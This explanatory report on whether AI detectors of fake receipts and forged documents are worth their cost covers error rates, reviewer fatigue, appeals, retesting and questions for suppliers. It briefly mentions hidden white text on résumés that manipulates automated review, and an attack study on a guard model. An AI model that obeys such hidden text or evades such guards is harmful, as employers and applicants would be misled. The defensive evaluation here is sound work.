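The detector pays for itself only if more than about 0.92% of receipts are fake. Most employers don't know their own rate. SAP Concur's 1% is just above this threshold and Expensify's rate of under 0.1% is far below it, although both figures include only what the companies' software flagged. The Emburse survey does not help much, because it counts people who have ever made a fake receipt, not the share of receipts that are fake.

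The detector's error rates are uncertain too. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) describes a watermark detector that its developers set to flag 5% of unmarked items. When they repeated this on 20 random splits of their data, the actual rate ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%. A receipt detector's rate may vary more or less, but if it varied by the same amount, the employer would face between 236 and 853 false alarms, and the result would range from a saving of about $3,050 to a loss of about $3,130.

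The choice of image generator matters just as much. The 59.41% is an average over ten combinations of generator and settings, across which the detector's results ranged from 22.94% to 95.23%. At 22.94%, the employer would lose about $2,860.

Reducing false alarms can be as valuable as catching more fakes. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 2.5% would save about $2,480 in review costs. The detector would have to catch about 87% of fakes, instead of 59%, to provide the same benefit.

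Some models may already do better than the detector in this example. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified 90% of receipts and lists correctly and never flagged a real one as fake, so it must have caught about 88% of the fakes. But the test included only 20 real images of this kind, and the same model caught 14% of the strongest generator's fakes across all types of picture. The employer would need to test the model on its own receipts.

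The employer could also match claims to card payments before using the detector. Suppose this clears 80% of genuine receipts and none of the fakes. The detector would then flag 99 genuine receipts and 59 fakes, and reviews would cost about $1,580. More than a third of the flagged receipts would be fake, because most genuine receipts would never reach the detector.

The median fake claim is for only $32, so the employer could review only larger flagged claims and people with several flags, and accept some losses on small fakes.

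Finding one fake can also lead to others. The 745 employees in AppZen's data claimed an average of about $199 each, so checking a person's earlier claims might roughly double the money recovered. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, cited by Dagens PS, puts the typical workplace fraud at $104,000 over twelve months. That figure covers workplace fraud of all kinds, so using it as the loss from a fake lunch receipt would make almost any detector look worthwhile.

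### When a missed forgery costs more

Suppose a bank uses a detector with the same error rates on 10,000 applications, of which ten (0.1%) contain forged identity documents. Assume each forged account costs the bank $2,000 and each review still costs $10. The detector stops about six forgeries, preventing $11,900 in losses, and the reviews cost $5,050. The bank saves about $6,800, although the employer in the previous example would have lost money at the same rate of fraud. At these costs, the detector pays for itself if at least one application in about 2,400 contains a forgery.

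This does not make the system safe. The four forgeries the system misses cost the bank about $8,100, which is more than the bank saves by using the detector, even excluding losses to anyone else. The error rates are also probably too optimistic for identity documents, since all nine systems Das and colleagues tested had serious problems with unfamiliar forgeries.

False alarms become more expensive too. The bank would delay about 500 honest applicants. If one in ten went elsewhere and each would have brought the bank $150, it would lose about $7,500, which is more than the saving. People whose documents are worn or unusual may face these delays repeatedly, so the bank should measure the false positive rate for each type of document and group of customers.

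A higher loss per forgery can justify a slower, more expensive check, such as reading the document's chip, but it doesn't necessarily justify a stricter setting on a poor detector.

### When reviewers cannot see the manipulation

The calculations so far assume that reviewers confirm every fake and clear every genuine item. Reviewers who only look at the picture will make many mistakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, 136 people without special training missed 29.1% of fake receipts and lists and called 51.3% of real ones fake. At those rates, reviewers of the 554 flagged receipts would catch 42 of the 59 fakes and wrongly reject about 254 of the 495 genuine ones. Accountants might do better, but Schneier quotes a Financial Times report that most AI-generated receipts are too convincing for human reviewers.

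Spending more time on a picture may not make people more accurate. In the same experiment, the fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72.0% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time. People probably spent longer on the harder pictures, so this does not mean that answering faster improves accuracy, but it suggests that people cannot make up for missing evidence by looking more carefully.

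Experienced staff can have the same difficulty with documents. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to change the names, addresses and identification numbers in genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms. Three people who had worked in lending reviewed the altered files without knowing they had been changed. They raised a concern that pointed to a real change in only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%).

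All 14 concerns came from numbers that did not match or accounts that no longer linked to each other. Reviewers noticed 9 of the 23 cases where account numbers disagreed within one file, and 5 of the 78 where the only disagreement was between files. Some reviewers also thought that transactions looked cropped or that backgrounds looked inconsistent, but the original statements looked that way too.

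This is weak evidence about lenders in general. The test involved three reviewers, each paid $25 or $30, and no genuine files, and the researchers work for a company that develops fraud detection products. They also knowingly left mismatched numbers in the files, and a more careful forger would have left fewer for the reviewers to find. But the result suggests having software compare numbers across all the files and people investigate the differences.

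For other attacks, too, reviewers need to see more than the normal image. A reviewer cannot see white text on a white page but can easily judge it if software displays it beside the résumé. An assessment should therefore state what evidence reviewers will receive for each kind of manipulation.

### When there are too many alerts

Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless cases may stop looking closely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation". People start to trust the software's answer instead of forming their own view, and repeated requests for approval wear down their attention. Because the reviews still take place, the organisation may not notice the problem until something serious goes wrong.

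People also miss a larger share of fakes when fakes are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people compared pairs of faces. They missed 25% of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. About a tenth of the flagged receipts in the example are fake. If the employer's staff also missed half of the fakes, they would stop only $3,000 of fraud, and the reviews would cost $5,500.

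Experience does not reliably prevent people from missing things that are rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also failed to detect fake IDs when fakes were rare. In medicine, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers on breast scans when 1% of cases had cancer but found the same cancers when half did.

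Laboratory tests may make human review look better than it is because they contain more fakes than reviewers normally see. *You shall not pass* estimates that under 1% of air passengers present a fake ID, while mismatches made up at least 10% of the cases in its experiments. An employer can measure its own reviewers by adding fake claims to their normal work without telling them which ones. Having more fakes to find may also help reviewers stay alert, but the system must block payment of the test claims.

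*Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the point, about AI in public services, that which cases reach reviewers matters as much as the reviewers' skill. Many systems send a case to staff when the model's stated confidence is low. But in *Can You Trust What You See?*, all four vision-language models were less accurate when they reported higher confidence. A system that relied on stated confidence could approve the worst mistakes automatically.

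Adding a second model may help less than adding a person. In one study, the models tended to make the same mistakes, while people's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models'.

### Independent checks and appeals

For each motive, the employer should name a record that would reveal the lie and that the sender cannot alter, such as a card record for an invented meal or an airline's booking for a family holiday. For invoices, a supplier's accounting system can send the bill directly to the customer's system. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI generated invoice* quotes Ian Pay as saying that this "essentially eradicates" the risk from AI-generated fakes. That seems right for an outsider who sends a forged PDF, if the customer accepts bills only through the new channel. It would not stop a real supplier from charging for work it never did, or a criminal from sending bills through a supplier's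 account they have taken over.

When nine in ten flags are wrong, the employer should ask for more evidence before accusing anyone. It could tell the claimant that the receipt needs another check and ask for the booking confirmation. If the employer still rejects the claim, any appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision and can reverse it. Successful appeals also reveal false positives that the employer can add to its tests.

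Staff learn almost nothing about missed fakes from appeals and find few of them through random checks. In the example, the detector passes about 9,446 receipts, of which 41 are fake. If staff thoroughly checked 200 of the passed receipts at random, they would have a 42% chance of finding no fakes.

### Keep records and test again

To be able to reconstruct a decision later, the employer should keep each claim's original file, the exact image and text the model received, the model's version and answer, and a record of any action by staff. Without the image the model received, nobody could tell whether it misread the receipt or never received the relevant part. Because these files contain personal information, the employer should limit who can see them and delete them when it no longer needs them.

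The employer should rerun its tests whenever the model, its instructions or the conversion software changes. *Beyond accuracy* recommends comparing configurations during the same period with fixed model versions, so that an unannounced update does not distort the result. Running the same files through an unchanged system several times shows how much its answers vary from run to run. *Beyond accuracy* also recommends recording who justifies the assessment, who can challenge it and what triggers action. The employer might act, for example, if the false positive rate is above 1.4% for two months in a row.

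Attackers can change their methods while the system stays the same. Business 2 Community reports that AI-generated receipts overtook fakes made from templates in AppZen's data in April 2026, 13 months after AppZen had found none. A detector that passed a test on template fakes in early 2025 might have missed most of the fakes a year later. The employer should regularly add fakes from new image generators and recent real cases to its tests.

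### What to ask a supplier

A supplier's headline figures can be accurate but a poor guide to how a system will perform on a customer's files. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) gives an example from the guard model study by Shi and colleagues, which reported false positive rates of 0.0% to 0.4% on unaltered pictures. The researchers had selected pictures that the guard model already classified as safe and replaced requests that set off false alarms. This was reasonable for measuring their attack, but the low rates don't show how often the guard model would reject ordinary requests.

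The employer could ask the supplier:

- How many genuine and fake receipts did you test, where did they come from, and did you remove any difficult ones?
- What were both error rates at the setting we would use, and how much did they vary between samples?
- Which image generators and editing tools did you test, and which gave the worst result?
- What were the attackers trying to achieve, how many attempts did they have, and did they know about your defences?
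- Does the model receive the page image, the extracted text or both, and does this change for long files?
- What happens to a file when a check fails or runs out of time?
- Will you tell us before you change the model, and can we keep the old version while we test the new one?
- Can we run our own attacks, export the records and publish the results to our staff?

If the supplier cannot answer, the employer can test the software before letting it decide any claims. The test could use several hundred past claims that the employer has matched to card payments, along with fake receipts that its staff make with different tools. It would not predict every future attack, but it would measure the software's error rates on the employer's own receipts.
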